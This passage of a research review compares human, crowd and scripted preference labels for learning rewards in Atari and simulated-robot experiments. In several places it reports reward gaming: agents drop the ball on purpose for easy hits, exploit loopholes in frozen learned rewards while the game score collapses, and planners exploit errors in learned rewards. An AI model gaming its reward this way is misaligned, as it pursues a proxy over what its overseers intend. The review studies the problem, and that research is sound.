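On HalfCheetah, a harder search nearly halves the benchmark return when the planner uses the learned reward, but raises it when the planner uses the benchmark reward. On Hopper, a harder search lowers the return even with the benchmark reward, because the robot often falls beyond the planner's 20-step horizon. The crowd labels therefore don't cause all of the loss on Hopper.

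Errors in the learned reward may well explain the HalfCheetah result. It could in principle reflect the crowd's goals instead, since a planner that pursued normal running more strictly might give up speed, but Bakshi and Bose saw the same pattern with scripted labels on a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer. With a reward model fitted to 500 labels, harder search lowered the return from 707 to 504, and the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs. Those labels were based on the benchmark's own goal, so the planner must have been exploiting errors in the learned reward. In their tests, the most effective remedy was collecting labels on the planner's own behaviour, which resembles the online labelling that Christiano and colleagues used.

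### A small, steady gap on HalfCheetah

The best candidate for a cost of different intent is a much smaller difference in Yuan and colleagues' HalfCheetah results. With IQL, crowd labels score below scripted labels on all three datasets and with both reward models:

| Dataset | Simple model, scripted | Simple model, crowd | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 47.0 | 43.3 | 45.10 | 43.24 |
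| Medium-replay | 43.0 | 38.0 | 40.63 | 39.49 |
| Medium-expert | 92.2 | 91.0 | 92.91 | 92.20 |

On the medium recordings, the 3.7-point difference with the simple model is much larger than the standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, although those deviations come from only three runs.

A difference in goals could produce this pattern. The crowdworkers' instructions put normal running before distance, while the benchmark reward does not depend on posture. HalfCheetah's episodes never end early, so a preference for steadiness can't give the agent extra steps, as it might in Hopper.

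However, random mistakes by the crowdworkers could produce the same pattern, and the gap isn't fully consistent. With CQL and the transformer, agents trained on the crowd labels score higher than those trained on scripted labels on all three HalfCheetah datasets, by 0.2 to 1.0 points.

Training agents on scripted labels with random errors would help to separate the two explanations. According to Bakshi and Bose, the crowd's HalfCheetah labels agree with the benchmark's ranking on 73% of pairs in the medium-replay data. Researchers could flip scripted labels at random until they also agree with the ranking on 73% of pairs, copy the crowd's share of ties, and train agents on the result. If these agents scored as low as those trained on crowd labels, random mistakes would be enough to explain the gap. If they scored higher, the crowd's disagreement with the benchmark would have to be systematic,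 perhaps because people prefer normal running or make more errors on certain kinds of clip. None of the four studies with both kinds of label includes this comparison.

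## Atari agents trained on human and on scripted labels

Unlike the locomotion studies, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Ibarz and colleagues, tests the effect of random mistakes by having a scripted teacher mislabel some clips. At the error rates the researchers saw in people, the agents' scores hardly changed in most games. Agents trained on human labels still scored clearly lower than those trained on scripted ones in Pong and Breakout, where the raters had rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring points. The learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball on purpose, which the raters almost certainly didn't want, so the lower scores probably don't just reflect a preference that the benchmark leaves out.

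Three studies trained Atari agents on both kinds of label and graded them by the game score, with different results:

| Study | Games | Training | Human labels per game | Runs with human labels | Human labels compared with scripted ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 7 | online | 5,500 | 1 | mostly similar or slightly worse |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 9 | online, after imitating recorded play | 3,400 or 6,800 | 1 for each number of labels | better in one game, clearly worse in three |
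| Yuan and colleagues | 5 | offline | 2,000 | 3 | higher average in all five |

### Human labels in Enduro and Q*bert

In most games, Christiano and colleagues found that 5,500 human labels were often about as useful as 3,300 scripted ones, or 40% fewer. They suggest that human labels were less useful because raters made mistakes, different contractors labelled the same run by different standards, and contractors worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate too many labels on a narrow range of situations.

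In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, while agents trained on scripted labels eventually scored close to those trained directly on the game's score. Christiano and colleagues think short clips of this game may be confusing to judge. A difference between the raters' goals and the game's is an unlikely cause, because the raters' instructions put changing the colour of the cubes first, and the game gives points for that.

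In the racing game Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars. A3C, the training algorithm Christiano and colleagues used, rarely passes a car by chance, so an agent trained on the game's reward has almost nothing to learn from, and scripted labels have the same weakness. The human raters rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels outscored the one trained directly on the game's reward.

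This advantage seems to depend on the algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues used DQN, which learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action. Without recorded human play, DQN scored 1,600 in Enduro with 6,800 scripted labels, while A3C had scored 0 with 5,500. In their main experiments, which added recorded play, human and scripted labels gave similar results in this game. In BeamRider, however, A3C scored higher than DQN with scripted labels, 10,000 to 3,000.

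### Four sources of a low score

In Ibarz and colleagues' main experiments, the agents first imitated an expert game tester, who had recorded three to nine episodes of each game. They then trained for 50 million steps on a learned reward. In the largest experiments, the raters gave 500 labels at the start and 6,300 more during training. At 750 labels per hour, the rate the researchers use in their calculations, that is about nine hours of labeling per game.

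| Game | Expert tester | Agent trained on scripted labels | Agent trained on the game's reward | Human labels compared with scripted ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | better |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 | clearly worse |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | similar |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | similar |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | clearly worse |
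| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 | clearly worse |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | similar |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | similar |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | similar |

The scripted-label scores come from runs with extra labels, which a program produced by always ranking the tester's play above the agent's early play. The last column compares runs without these extra labels. Even with error-free scripted labels, agents scored lower than directly trained agents in seven of the nine games.

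Ibarz and colleagues list four possible sources of a low score. With either human or scripted labels, the reward model may fit the labels badly, or the agent may fail to collect much of the learned reward. Human labels can also contain mistakes or reflect a goal that differs from the game's.

To check the fit, they compared the reward model's loss with the lowest loss possible on the labels. Ties keep this minimum above zero, because the best prediction for a tie is 50%, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.69. If 80% of the labels are ties, for example, the average loss can't fall below 0.55. In Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge the loss stayed fairly close to the minimum. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum, but this did little harm. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by one point, and the script then labels the higher-scoring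 one as better. The reward model missed these tiny differences but learned the events that matter, such as crashes.

The researchers also plotted the learned reward against the game's reward, with both summed over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two rewards differ only in scale and zero point, all the points lie on a straight line. With scripted labels, the learned reward was reasonably well aligned in most games, so Ibarz and colleagues ruled out a bad fit. With human labels, it did not align in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the three games where human labels led to clearly lower scores.

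In Q*bert, the plots show that the reward from a model trained on human labels doesn't reflect whether the agent covered one cube or two within a short clip. This difference hardly matters, because the learned reward follows the score well over 1,000 steps. On walking, running and standing tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* similarly reports that agents trained on human and on scripted labels can perform about equally well even when the labels don't agree closely.

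That leaves labelling mistakes and differing goals as possible explanations for the poor results in Pong and Breakout. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% in their human labels, then had a scripted teacher mislabel clips at various rates. Errors at the human level had little effect in most games. One reason may be that the reward model already assumes that 10% of answers are random, which allows for about 5% wrong labels because half of the random answers would be right by luck. Random mistakes therefore don't explain the poor results in these two games.

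In Montezuma's Revenge, the same error rates significantly hurt performance. Treasure is rare, so most pairs of clips contain no points and should be ties. If 200 of 6,800 pairs show a treasure and a rater wrongly picks a winner in 5% of the rest, the 330 false preferences outnumber the 200 real ones. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the low score partly to such errors and partly to a difference in goals, but their experiment can't show how much each contributed.

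Ibarz and colleagues don't explain how they identified mistakes. If they counted every label that contradicts the score, a deliberate preference for hitting the ball would appear as an error. Their plots also favour the script, because they compare the best of three scripted runs, which had the extra labels, with the only human run, which didn't.

Good alignment in the plots doesn't guarantee a safe reward either. The researchers froze reward models from successful runs and trained agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, these agents raised the learned reward by exploiting loopholes, while the game score collapsed.

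The list of four sources also leaves out timing. The script labelled new clips after every 100,000 steps of training, while people labelled them about every six hours, or 1.2 million steps. Human labels therefore often described behaviour that the agent no longer showed. This delay could lower the score even if the raters made no mistakes and wanted exactly what the game rewards.

### Punishing death and rewarding hits

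In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters punished deaths, which don't reduce the score, and the agent became passive. The raters probably did dislike deaths, but that can't justify such a large loss of score. Suppose a person would give up 100 points to avoid one death, and the best-scoring explorer dies four times per game. Q, the unwanted part of the benchmark reward, is then the 100 points per death that the benchmark doesn't deduct. By the bound in the proof, the explorer this person likes best scores at most 400 points less than the best-scoring one. The expert tester averaged 33,220 points, so an explorer that avoids danger by hardly moving gives up far more than 400.

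The labels may have caused the passive behaviour, because a preference label records which clip is better but not by how much. To learn that a key is worth the risk of dying, the reward model would need comparisons that involve both, such as a clip with a key and a death against an uneventful clip. These are very rare. Pairs in which the explorer dies in one clip and nothing happens in the other are probably common, and a rater will choose the uneventful clip almost every time. The reward model can fit those choices with a very large penalty for death. Once the agent has stopped moving, its new clips all look alike, so further labels do little to make it move again.

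In Pong and Breakout, the raters prioritized hitting the ball over scoring. Ibarz and colleagues report that it was then sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. Neither a rater who likes long rallies nor one who wants to win would want this. The raters had apparently tried to encourage a useful intermediate step, but the learned reward made that step a goal in itself. Rewarding progress in this way can change which policy is best, as with the bicycle that rode in circles.

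The contractors may have been following instructions. Ibarz and colleagues instructed them, as Christiano and colleagues had, to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. For Breakout, Christiano and colleagues' written guide lists hitting the ball first, ahead of breaking blocks. It also calls any clip in which the agent dies "definitely bad". If the contractors used this guide, both preferences came at least partly from the researchers. For Pong, however, the guide mentions only getting the ball past the opponent's paddle and keeping it from getting past one's own, so there the contractors went beyond their instructions.

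Human labelers may have had little to judge in Pong except how the agent played, because each clip lasts 1.7 seconds and many end before either side wins a point. If neither clip in a pair includes a point, a scripted teacher labels the pair a tie. A person may still prefer one clip because its agent returned the ball while the agent in the other was out of position.

That preference is a sound judgement of how well the agent played, since returning the ball is nearly always the right move. But the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that the rater compared the total reward in each clip, so the reward model treats every hit as valuable in itself, however the agent came by it.

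*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether training raters can reduce this mismatch. One group learned to compare clips by total reward, and another by regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. A control group learned neither rule. Reward functions fitted with the regret formula led to near-optimal behaviour more often when the labels came from the regret group than when they came from the control group. Labels from the total-reward group, fitted with the total-reward formula, gave comparatively poor results. How raters understand their task can therefore change the learned reward, but teaching them to compare total reward, as the usual formula assumes they do, doesn't necessarily help.

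In the reviews published by the conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer of Ibarz and colleagues' paper found it unclear whether the human labels did badly because the people were inexperienced or because "humans are bad at providing preference feedback". Ibarz and colleagues' own analysis supports part of the criticism. They noticed that raters preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, but instead of exploring more, the agent got stuck in repetitive, fruitless behaviour, which they call "reward pits". This tendency to reward progress isn't always harmful. Ibarz and colleagues also use it to explain the better result in Beamrider, as Christiano and colleagues do for Enduro.

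In a second Enduro experiment, Christiano and colleagues chose a goal that differed from the game's. They wanted the car to stay level with the others, and labelled about 1,300 pairs of clips accordingly. The agent learned to keep almost exactly even with other moving cars for a substantial part of the episode. Enduro requires the player to overtake a certain number of cars each day, so this agent should score badly even though it did much of what its raters wanted. The researchers had stated their goal beforehand and could check the result against it, but for the passive explorer and the dropped balls, nobody reported asking the raters whether they liked the agent their labels had produced.

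### Crowd labels ahead in five games

Yuan and colleagues trained their Atari agents offline with a version of CQL, on recordings from a middle stage of another agent's training. The table shows the average game score and standard deviation over three runs:

| Game | Benchmark reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
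| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Agents trained on crowd labels have the higher average in every game. If the two kinds of label were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 32, so the consistent direction is some evidence that crowd labels are better. But the leads in Boxing, Enduro and Pong are far smaller than one standard deviation. In Q*bert, the ranges don't overlap, but the scripted runs vary so much that the lead is only about 2.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence with three runs on each side. Only Breakout shows a large and fairly clear difference.

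Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details of the game that a simple reward function can't easily express. They may be right, but the agents are graded by the game score, which is itself a simple reward function. Labels that reflect details the score ignores can raise the score only indirectly, by making the learned reward easier to train on. The crowdworkers also had little room to pursue a goal of their own, because their instructions for Breakout, Enduro and Q*bert end with the rule that the clip with more scoring is better, which is also the scripted teacher's rule. The labels are therefore a better test of how well people can apply the benchmark's goal than of whether they share it.

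The more surprising Breakout result is the score of 3.0 with scripted labels, barely above the 1.7 points of random play. Agents can learn this game from scripted labels, since Christiano and colleagues' agents reached 20 points with them, and 50 with enough labels. Something must have gone wrong in Yuan and colleagues' runs with scripted labels.

One possible cause is the lost ball, which doesn't change the score when it happens. Suppose the agent returns the ball in one two-second clip and misses it in another, and breaks no blocks in either. A script that only adds up points would label the pair a tie. The crowdworkers were told to play the game for at least ten minutes, so they would know that a lost ball means lost chances to score, and many would probably prefer the return despite the rule about scoring. Christiano and colleagues avoided part of this problem by adding a penalty for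 the end of a game to their script.

### Why the results differ

If that explanation is right, a preference for hitting the ball helped in Yuan and colleagues' Breakout experiment but hurt in Ibarz and colleagues'. Yuan and colleagues' use of offline training could account for the difference. The recordings presumably contain few cases of an agent dropping the ball to get an easy hit, and CQL keeps the agent close to recorded behaviour. An agent trained this way can benefit from a reward for hits without finding the loophole in it, whereas Ibarz and colleagues' agents had 50 million steps to find it.

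Offline labelling also removes the problem of timing, since it made no difference when Yuan and colleagues' crowd labelled their fixed set of recordings. The worked examples and the accuracy filter probably helped too. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors only one or two sentences on each game and told them to play it for five minutes.

The number of labels explains less, since Yuan and colleagues used the fewest and got the best results relative to scripted labels. In Ibarz and colleagues' study, extra human labels significantly improved the score in Pong, while a few scripted labels were enough to solve the game. But Yuan and colleagues' agents averaged 18.6 in Pong, close to the maximum of 21, with only 2,000 crowd labels.

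Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Christiano and colleagues did one run per game with human labels, and Ibarz and colleagues did one for each number of labels. With scripted labels, both did three runs in each case. Breakout scores depend heavily on whether an agent discovers how to bounce the ball behind the wall. The expert tester's recordings don't show this trick, so each agent had to find it alone. A single human-label run that missed it could look clearly worse than the scripted runs even if the labels were equally good.

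## People's judgements of behaviour set against the benchmark reward

The experiments with human and scripted labels graded agents mainly by benchmark return, so they can't show whether people would have preferred the low-scoring agents. In a few studies, people did judge the agents' behaviour. Their judgements differed most clearly from the benchmark when students almost unanimously found a simulated humanoid that walked up stairs more natural than one that rolled up them, although the rolling one had the higher return. In other comparisons with reported scores, the agent people preferred usually scored about as high as its rival or higher.

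### A Walker on one leg

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained the Control Suite's Walker on its benchmark reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. They then trained a Walker on 200 preference labels of their own, and it walked on both legs. Each label compared two one-second clips, and the labelling took at most an hour.

The Walker benchmark reward doesn't favour the one-legged walk that Lee and colleagues call reward exploitation. Walking on one leg and walking on two both get the full reward if the torso stays upright and the speed is at least 1 m/s, so which gait an agent learns depends on the training algorithm and on chance. The case shows that two gaits can both get a perfect score even when people prefer one of them, but not that the preferred gait scores lower.

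The benchmark return of the human-trained Walker would help to settle that, but neither the paper nor its supplement gives it. A return near 1,000 would mean that the labels improved the gait without lowering the benchmark reward. A Walker that strolls upright at 0.8 m/s would get (5 × 0.8 + 1) / 6 = 0.83 points per step, or 833 per episode, and would be an example of the loss that the proof allows. Lee and colleagues do report returns for agents trained on scripted labels, and after 1,400 labels those agents matched the ones trained on the benchmark reward. They judged the human-trained Walker by how its gait looked.

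The researchers gave the labels and judged the gaits themselves, and they don't say how often each gait appeared across training runs. The two Walkers may also have differed in more than their reward, because PEBBLE lets the agent explore freely before the first label. A third Walker, trained by the same method on 200 scripted labels, would have shown whether the human labels or the method led the Walker to use both legs. Lee and colleagues could train a four-legged robot to wave whichever leg they chose, which is some evidence that the labels did.

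People sometimes ask for behaviour that contradicts the benchmark. Kim and colleagues used 300 labels to teach the Gym Hopper a double backflip. Under Hopper's standard rules, the episode ends when the torso tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, so a Hopper that did exactly what its raters wanted would score almost nothing. The mismatch is obvious here because the benchmark rewards hopping forward. It is harder to notice when the raters want a robot to walk and the benchmark also rewards walking.

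### The same clips, labelled by people and by a script

Kim and colleagues also measured how often their own labels for pairs of three-second clips agreed with those of a scripted teacher. They describe the disagreement as "quite high" on all tasks and warn that tests with scripted teachers can mislead. Bakshi and Bose found 73% agreement for the crowd's HalfCheetah labels, which gives a rough idea of the possible scale, though the raters were different. Ties may explain some of the disagreement, because people could call two clips equal while this script always picked a winner.

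Kim and colleagues' main example comes from AntMaze, in which the four-legged Ant must get through a maze to a goal. They told raters to mark down an ant heading away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other ant. For example, one ant might move from 5 metres away from the goal to 6, while another moves from 9 metres away to 7. A script that rewards closeness ranks the first ant higher, because its average distance is 5.5 metres against 8, but a person following the instructions prefers the second because it is moving towards the goal.

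Here the person and the script both rate the ants on reaching the goal, but they rate a fragment of the journey differently. A script that compared the change in distance would agree with the person, since the second ant moved 2 metres closer to the goal and the first moved 1 metre further away. A low agreement rate therefore doesn't show that people reject the benchmark's goal.

The rate also depends on which reward the script uses. Kim and colleagues describe AntMaze's task reward as zero until the ant comes within a fixed distance of the goal, so most pairs of clips should have equal total rewards. Yet in one of their examples the script selects an ant because it is closer to the goal, which suggests that the script used some measure of distance instead. That ant had flipped onto its back, and the human rater preferred the one that was further away but still upright. In a pair of Walker2d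 clips, the script similarly did not account for a fall, which makes the robot lose most of its reward only after the clip ends.

Despite the disagreement over clips, agents trained with the transformer reward model scored about the same in the mazes with human labels (49.35 on average) as with scripted ones (50.00). In individual mazes, the scores differed by up to 25 points, sometimes in favour of human labels and sometimes in favour of scripted ones.

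Kim and colleagues compared AntMaze agents by eye. In 40 trials, they paired runs by agents trained with different reward models, hid which was which, and chose the better run themselves. They preferred the agents trained with their transformer to those trained with the standard model or the LSTM. The transformer agents also had the highest benchmark score, 49.35, compared with 20.16 for the standard model and 24.29 for the LSTM.

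This agreement is weak evidence about style of movement, however, because the judges skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally. If the transformer's agents reach the goal 49% of the time and the standard model's 20%, and the results are independent, then only one ant arrives in about five out of six of the remaining pairs. Almost any judge would choose that ant. None of the agents had trained on the benchmark reward, either, so the comparison didn't test whether people prefer a preference-trained ant to a benchmark-trained one.

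### Natural motion and return

A larger study used judges who hadn't built the agents. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (Hansen, S V and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of controlling a simulated humanoid with 56 joints. TD-MPC2, an existing algorithm, learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. Puppeteer, the researchers' own system, has two levels. The lower level first learns to imitate 836 recordings of human movement. The upper level then learns the task by giving the lower one target positions for the head, hands and feet.

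The comparison of TD-MPC2 and Puppeteer tests whether the benchmark return ranks agents as people would. It doesn't test learned rewards, because both agents trained on the same task rewards. In the five tasks that the students judged, the reward is proportional to forward speed and has no term for style.

Hansen and colleagues showed 46 university students pairs of ten-second clips and asked which humanoid moved more like a real human. Each student judged two pairs per task. The table adds up the answers and sets them beside the returns:

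| Task | TD-MPC2 more natural | Equally natural | Puppeteer more natural | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 2 | 90 | similar |
| Hurdles | 0 | 0 | 92 | similar |
| Walls | 1 | 2 | 89 | similar |
| Gaps | 0 | 0 | 92 | similar |
| Stairs | 1 | 5 | 86 | TD-MPC2 higher |

The students preferred Puppeteer in 97.6% of their answers. On the first four tasks, the two agents earn nearly the same return, although people tell them apart almost every time, as with the one-legged Walker. On the stairs, TD-MPC2 earned the higher return, but the students preferred Puppeteer. TD-MPC2 gained its advantage there by moving forward faster, through what Hansen and colleagues describe as rolling up the stairs. They plot the returns only as curves averaged over three training runs, so the number of points lost by walking is approximate.

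The designers had tried to rule out such behaviour by ending an episode if anything other than a foot touched the floor. TD-MPC2 moved even less realistically without that rule, but the rule evidently didn't prevent the rolling.

All the students saw the same ten pairs of clips, so the 460 answers are very strong evidence of what people think of those clips, but weaker evidence of what they would think of other runs by the same agents. The study also doesn't show that a learned reward would produce the walking behaviour, because Puppeteer got its style from recorded human movement.

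Yuan and colleagues got a natural style from labels. Their raters compared clips of the Control Suite's Walker separately on speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and "humanness". The trained agent takes a target between 0 and 1 for each quality. To test humanness, they made three clips with it set to 0.1, 0.6 and 1, and asked five people who didn't know the settings to pick the most and least human-like. All five identified the most human-like clip, which would happen by chance once in 243 times, and four identified the least. Three clips are very few, but the result suggests that people broadly agree on what a human-like walk is and that a reward model can learn it from them. Yuan and colleagues list their reliance on predefined rewards for grading as an unsolved problem.

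### Choosing a reward by people's preferences

In the stairs task, the agent people preferred had a lower return, but a study of another humanoid found no such conflict. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions as computer code and used people's preferences to decide which ones to keep. They trained an agent on each function and showed people 30- to 40-second videos of pairs of agents. An Elo system turned people's choices into ratings. GPT-4 then altered a highly rated function or combined two of them, using comments from the raters. This cycle ran for seven generations of 16 functions, with ten people per generation judging 20 pairs each.

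New judges then compared the best agent from each method with one trained on Gymnasium's Humanoid reward. The table below includes Eureka, an earlier system that keeps only the best reward function from each round. Hazra and colleagues also ran a version of each system that replaced the human raters with a handwritten score for moving fast without falling.

| Source of the humanoid's reward | Elo rating from new judges |
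|---|---|
| REvolve with human feedback | 1586 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1557 |
| REvolve with the handwritten score | 1514 |
| Eureka with the handwritten score | 1434 |
| Gymnasium's benchmark reward | 1407 |

The agent trained on the benchmark reward came last. In chess, a 179-point rating gap means the stronger player should win about 74% of the time. That percentage is only a rough guide to how often people chose REvolve's humanoid, because the ratings here started at 1500 and rest on far fewer comparisons than a chess player's.

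The benchmark-trained humanoid also came last on the handwritten score, which, much like the benchmark reward, measures speed and staying upright. People therefore didn't have to give up speed or balance to get the movement they liked. REvolve even got a higher handwritten score when people chose the reward functions than when the functions were selected using that score. The raters' comments may explain this, because they gave GPT-4 more information than a record of speeds would.

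A difference in goals is therefore not the most likely reason the benchmark reward did poorly. Humanoid's large survival bonus lets an agent collect most of the available reward early on by standing still, so REvolve's functions may have been easier to learn from. REvolve could also choose among 112 reward functions, while the benchmark had only one. Some of the resulting advantage may be luck, because picking the best of many training runs favours runs that happened to go well, and Hazra and colleagues repeated the whole search only twice.

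### Ratings from a language model

Some recent locomotion research has replaced human raters with AI models. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, entirely on preference labels from GPT-5-mini. They describe two related systems, LAPP and DAPPER, that also get their feedback from AI models. Such studies can show that a cheap source of labels works, but they can't show what people want.

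GPT-5-mini received a series of measurements from each run, not a video. It compared pairs of runs separately on how well the robot kept to the commanded speed, how stable it was and how smoothly it moved. Chen and colleagues checked its answers on 100 pairs against a handwritten expert reward. Its answers matched the corresponding part of that reward on 88% of pairs for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. When they asked for one overall judgement instead, its answers matched the full reward on only 63% of pairs.

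Chen and colleagues call these figures "ranking accuracy", which assumes that the expert reward is always right. In the remaining 37%, the language model may be wrong, or the expert reward may weight speed and stability differently than a person would. Human judgements of the same 100 pairs would distinguish the two. The finding that MAPL matches or beats the expert reward doesn't show which explanation is right either, because the trained robots were graded mainly by how closely they followed the commanded speed.

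The expert reward includes several terms that the usual benchmark rewards leave out, so an engineer can evidently write down part of what makes a good gait. It has a term for how long the feet stay in the air, and penalties for abrupt changes in the motor commands, joints hitting their limits and leg collisions.

### Whether natural movement is part of the task

One can object that looking natural was not part of any of these robots' tasks. The Walker's task is to move forward upright at 1 m/s, and it does that on one leg. People may dislike the result only because they expect a two-legged body to move like their own. A robot's joints and weight differ from a person's, so its best gait could look odd to them. If so, the preference for natural movement is a bias in the raters, and the benchmark reward should not include it.

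Hansen and colleagues' study is a poor measure of overall quality because it asked students which clip looked more human, not which humanoid did the job better or which one they preferred. A student could consistently choose the walking humanoid and still think that rolling was the better way up the stairs. A fairer test would tell people what the robot is for and then ask which run they prefer. Hazra and colleagues came closer by asking judges to pick the video they preferred, and the benchmark-trained humanoid lost there too.

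In other studies, the researchers made natural movement part of the task. Kim and colleagues' instructions for Walker2d give walking on one leg as an example of abnormal walking, which raters should mark down even if the robot gets further. Labels collected under this rule don't show whether people would object to one-legged walking without being told to. But the rule makes walking on two legs the intended behaviour, so a benchmark that doesn't distinguish the two gaits is a poor test of whether the agent learned it.

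Odd movement can also cause practical problems. A humanoid that rolls up a staircase would probably damage itself and couldn't carry anything. The benchmark reward doesn't penalize either problem, so a high return isn't evidence that the unnatural solution is good.

A related objection is that raters judge by appearance and so miss things like energy use and the load on the joints. A smooth walk could drain the battery faster than an ugly one. Kim and colleagues told their raters to consider energy, but even with that instruction, raters have little evidence of it beyond visible signs of strain such as hard landings or shaking.

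How much it matters that raters overlook energy use depends on the robot. The Control Suite's Walker reward has no control cost, so it doesn't account for energy use either. For Gymnasium's Walker2d, suppose people prefer a gait that runs all six motors at 70% of full strength to one that runs them at 50%. The extra effort lowers the benchmark reward by about 1.4 points per episode, too little to notice in the score. On Ant, which has eight motors and a much higher penalty for effort, the same difference lowers the reward by 960 points. For an owner who cares about energy, the Ant gait that raters prefer may therefore be the worse one.

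## Other ways to measure a learned reward

Any grade for a learned reward needs to be compared with a control, the grade of a reward that contains no information about the task. Researchers can get this control by replacing every reward with the same number, or with a random one, and training an agent as usual. If the learned reward doesn't clearly beat the control, its grade is no evidence that the agent learned anything from the labels.

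### Constant and random rewards

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran this control on the D4RL recordings. They trained agents with advantage-weighted regression, an offline algorithm, on three rewards: the benchmark reward, the dataset's average reward at every step, and zero at every step. These are some of the benchmark returns, averaged over three runs:

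| Dataset | Benchmark reward | Constant average | Zero | Random policy | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 670 | 402 | 561 | −286 | 11.4% |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
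| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 | 0% |
| Maze2D, medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86.3% |

The last column is the gap between the benchmark reward and the best of the three alternatives, divided by the gap between the benchmark reward and the worst. For HalfCheetah medium that is 112 / 4,382, or 2.5%. In these Hopper datasets, a constant reward did slightly better than the benchmark reward. The maze recordings, in contrast, show a ball rolling to many places, so the agent needs a reward to identify the goal. Shin and colleagues recommend testing learned rewards only on datasets where the loss is large.

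They show that with a reward of zero, advantage-weighted regression copies the recordings. But some of the 0% losses may be due to a weak algorithm. On recordings of an expert Hopper, whose return in D4RL is above 3,000, their agent had a return of only 572 even with the benchmark reward.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the control with stronger algorithms and ten runs each. They also added a third uninformative reward, the benchmark reward multiplied by −1. The table shows normalised scores for IQL, the algorithm that most of the studies with human labels used. The last row is calculated from the scores for the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert recordings of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

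| Dataset | Benchmark reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 61.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 111.0 | 106.2 | 71.5 | 70.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 94.8 | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |
| Average of nine datasets | 73.7 | 48.8 | 46.2 | 41.8 |

Agents trained on a reward of zero got two thirds of the average score of agents trained on the benchmark reward. The scores Yuan and colleagues report, 73.29 for crowd labels and 81.63 for the benchmark reward, are therefore more usefully compared with a floor of about 49 than with zero. The exact floor would depend on their version of the algorithm.

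The high scores on Hopper medium come from how the recordings end. A recording stops when the robot falls, so the long ones show robots that stayed up, and these also have the highest returns. Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the data when they used a wrong reward, so the survival instinct of offline algorithms also kept the robot from falling. On HalfCheetah, where all recordings have the same length, the wrong rewards did no better than imitation in most cases. Li and colleagues also used the benchmark score to tune each algorithm separately for each reward. This makes the wrong rewards look better than they should, since a researcher without a benchmark couldn't do the same.

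Uninformative rewards can also score well when the agent practises in the simulator. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied imitation methods in which a network D estimates the probability that a step came from an expert, and the agent's reward is −log(1 − D). They left D untrained, so it output 0.5 for every step and the reward was always 0.69. On Hopper, this agent reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's.

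A Hopper also earns that by standing still, and any positive constant reward encourages it to do so. The alternative formula log(D) would give −0.69 per step and encourage falling. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two effects survival bias and termination bias. Kostrikov and colleagues removed them by also learning a reward for the state after the episode has ended.

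A constant-reward control shows how much of a score can be achieved without any information from the learned reward. If a constant reward gets a normalised score of 31 on Hopper and a learned reward gets 62, the learned reward has covered 31 of the remaining 69 points, or 45%. Both scores are still calculated with the benchmark's reward function, so the control doesn't correct flaws in how that function defines good behaviour.

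### Training a second agent

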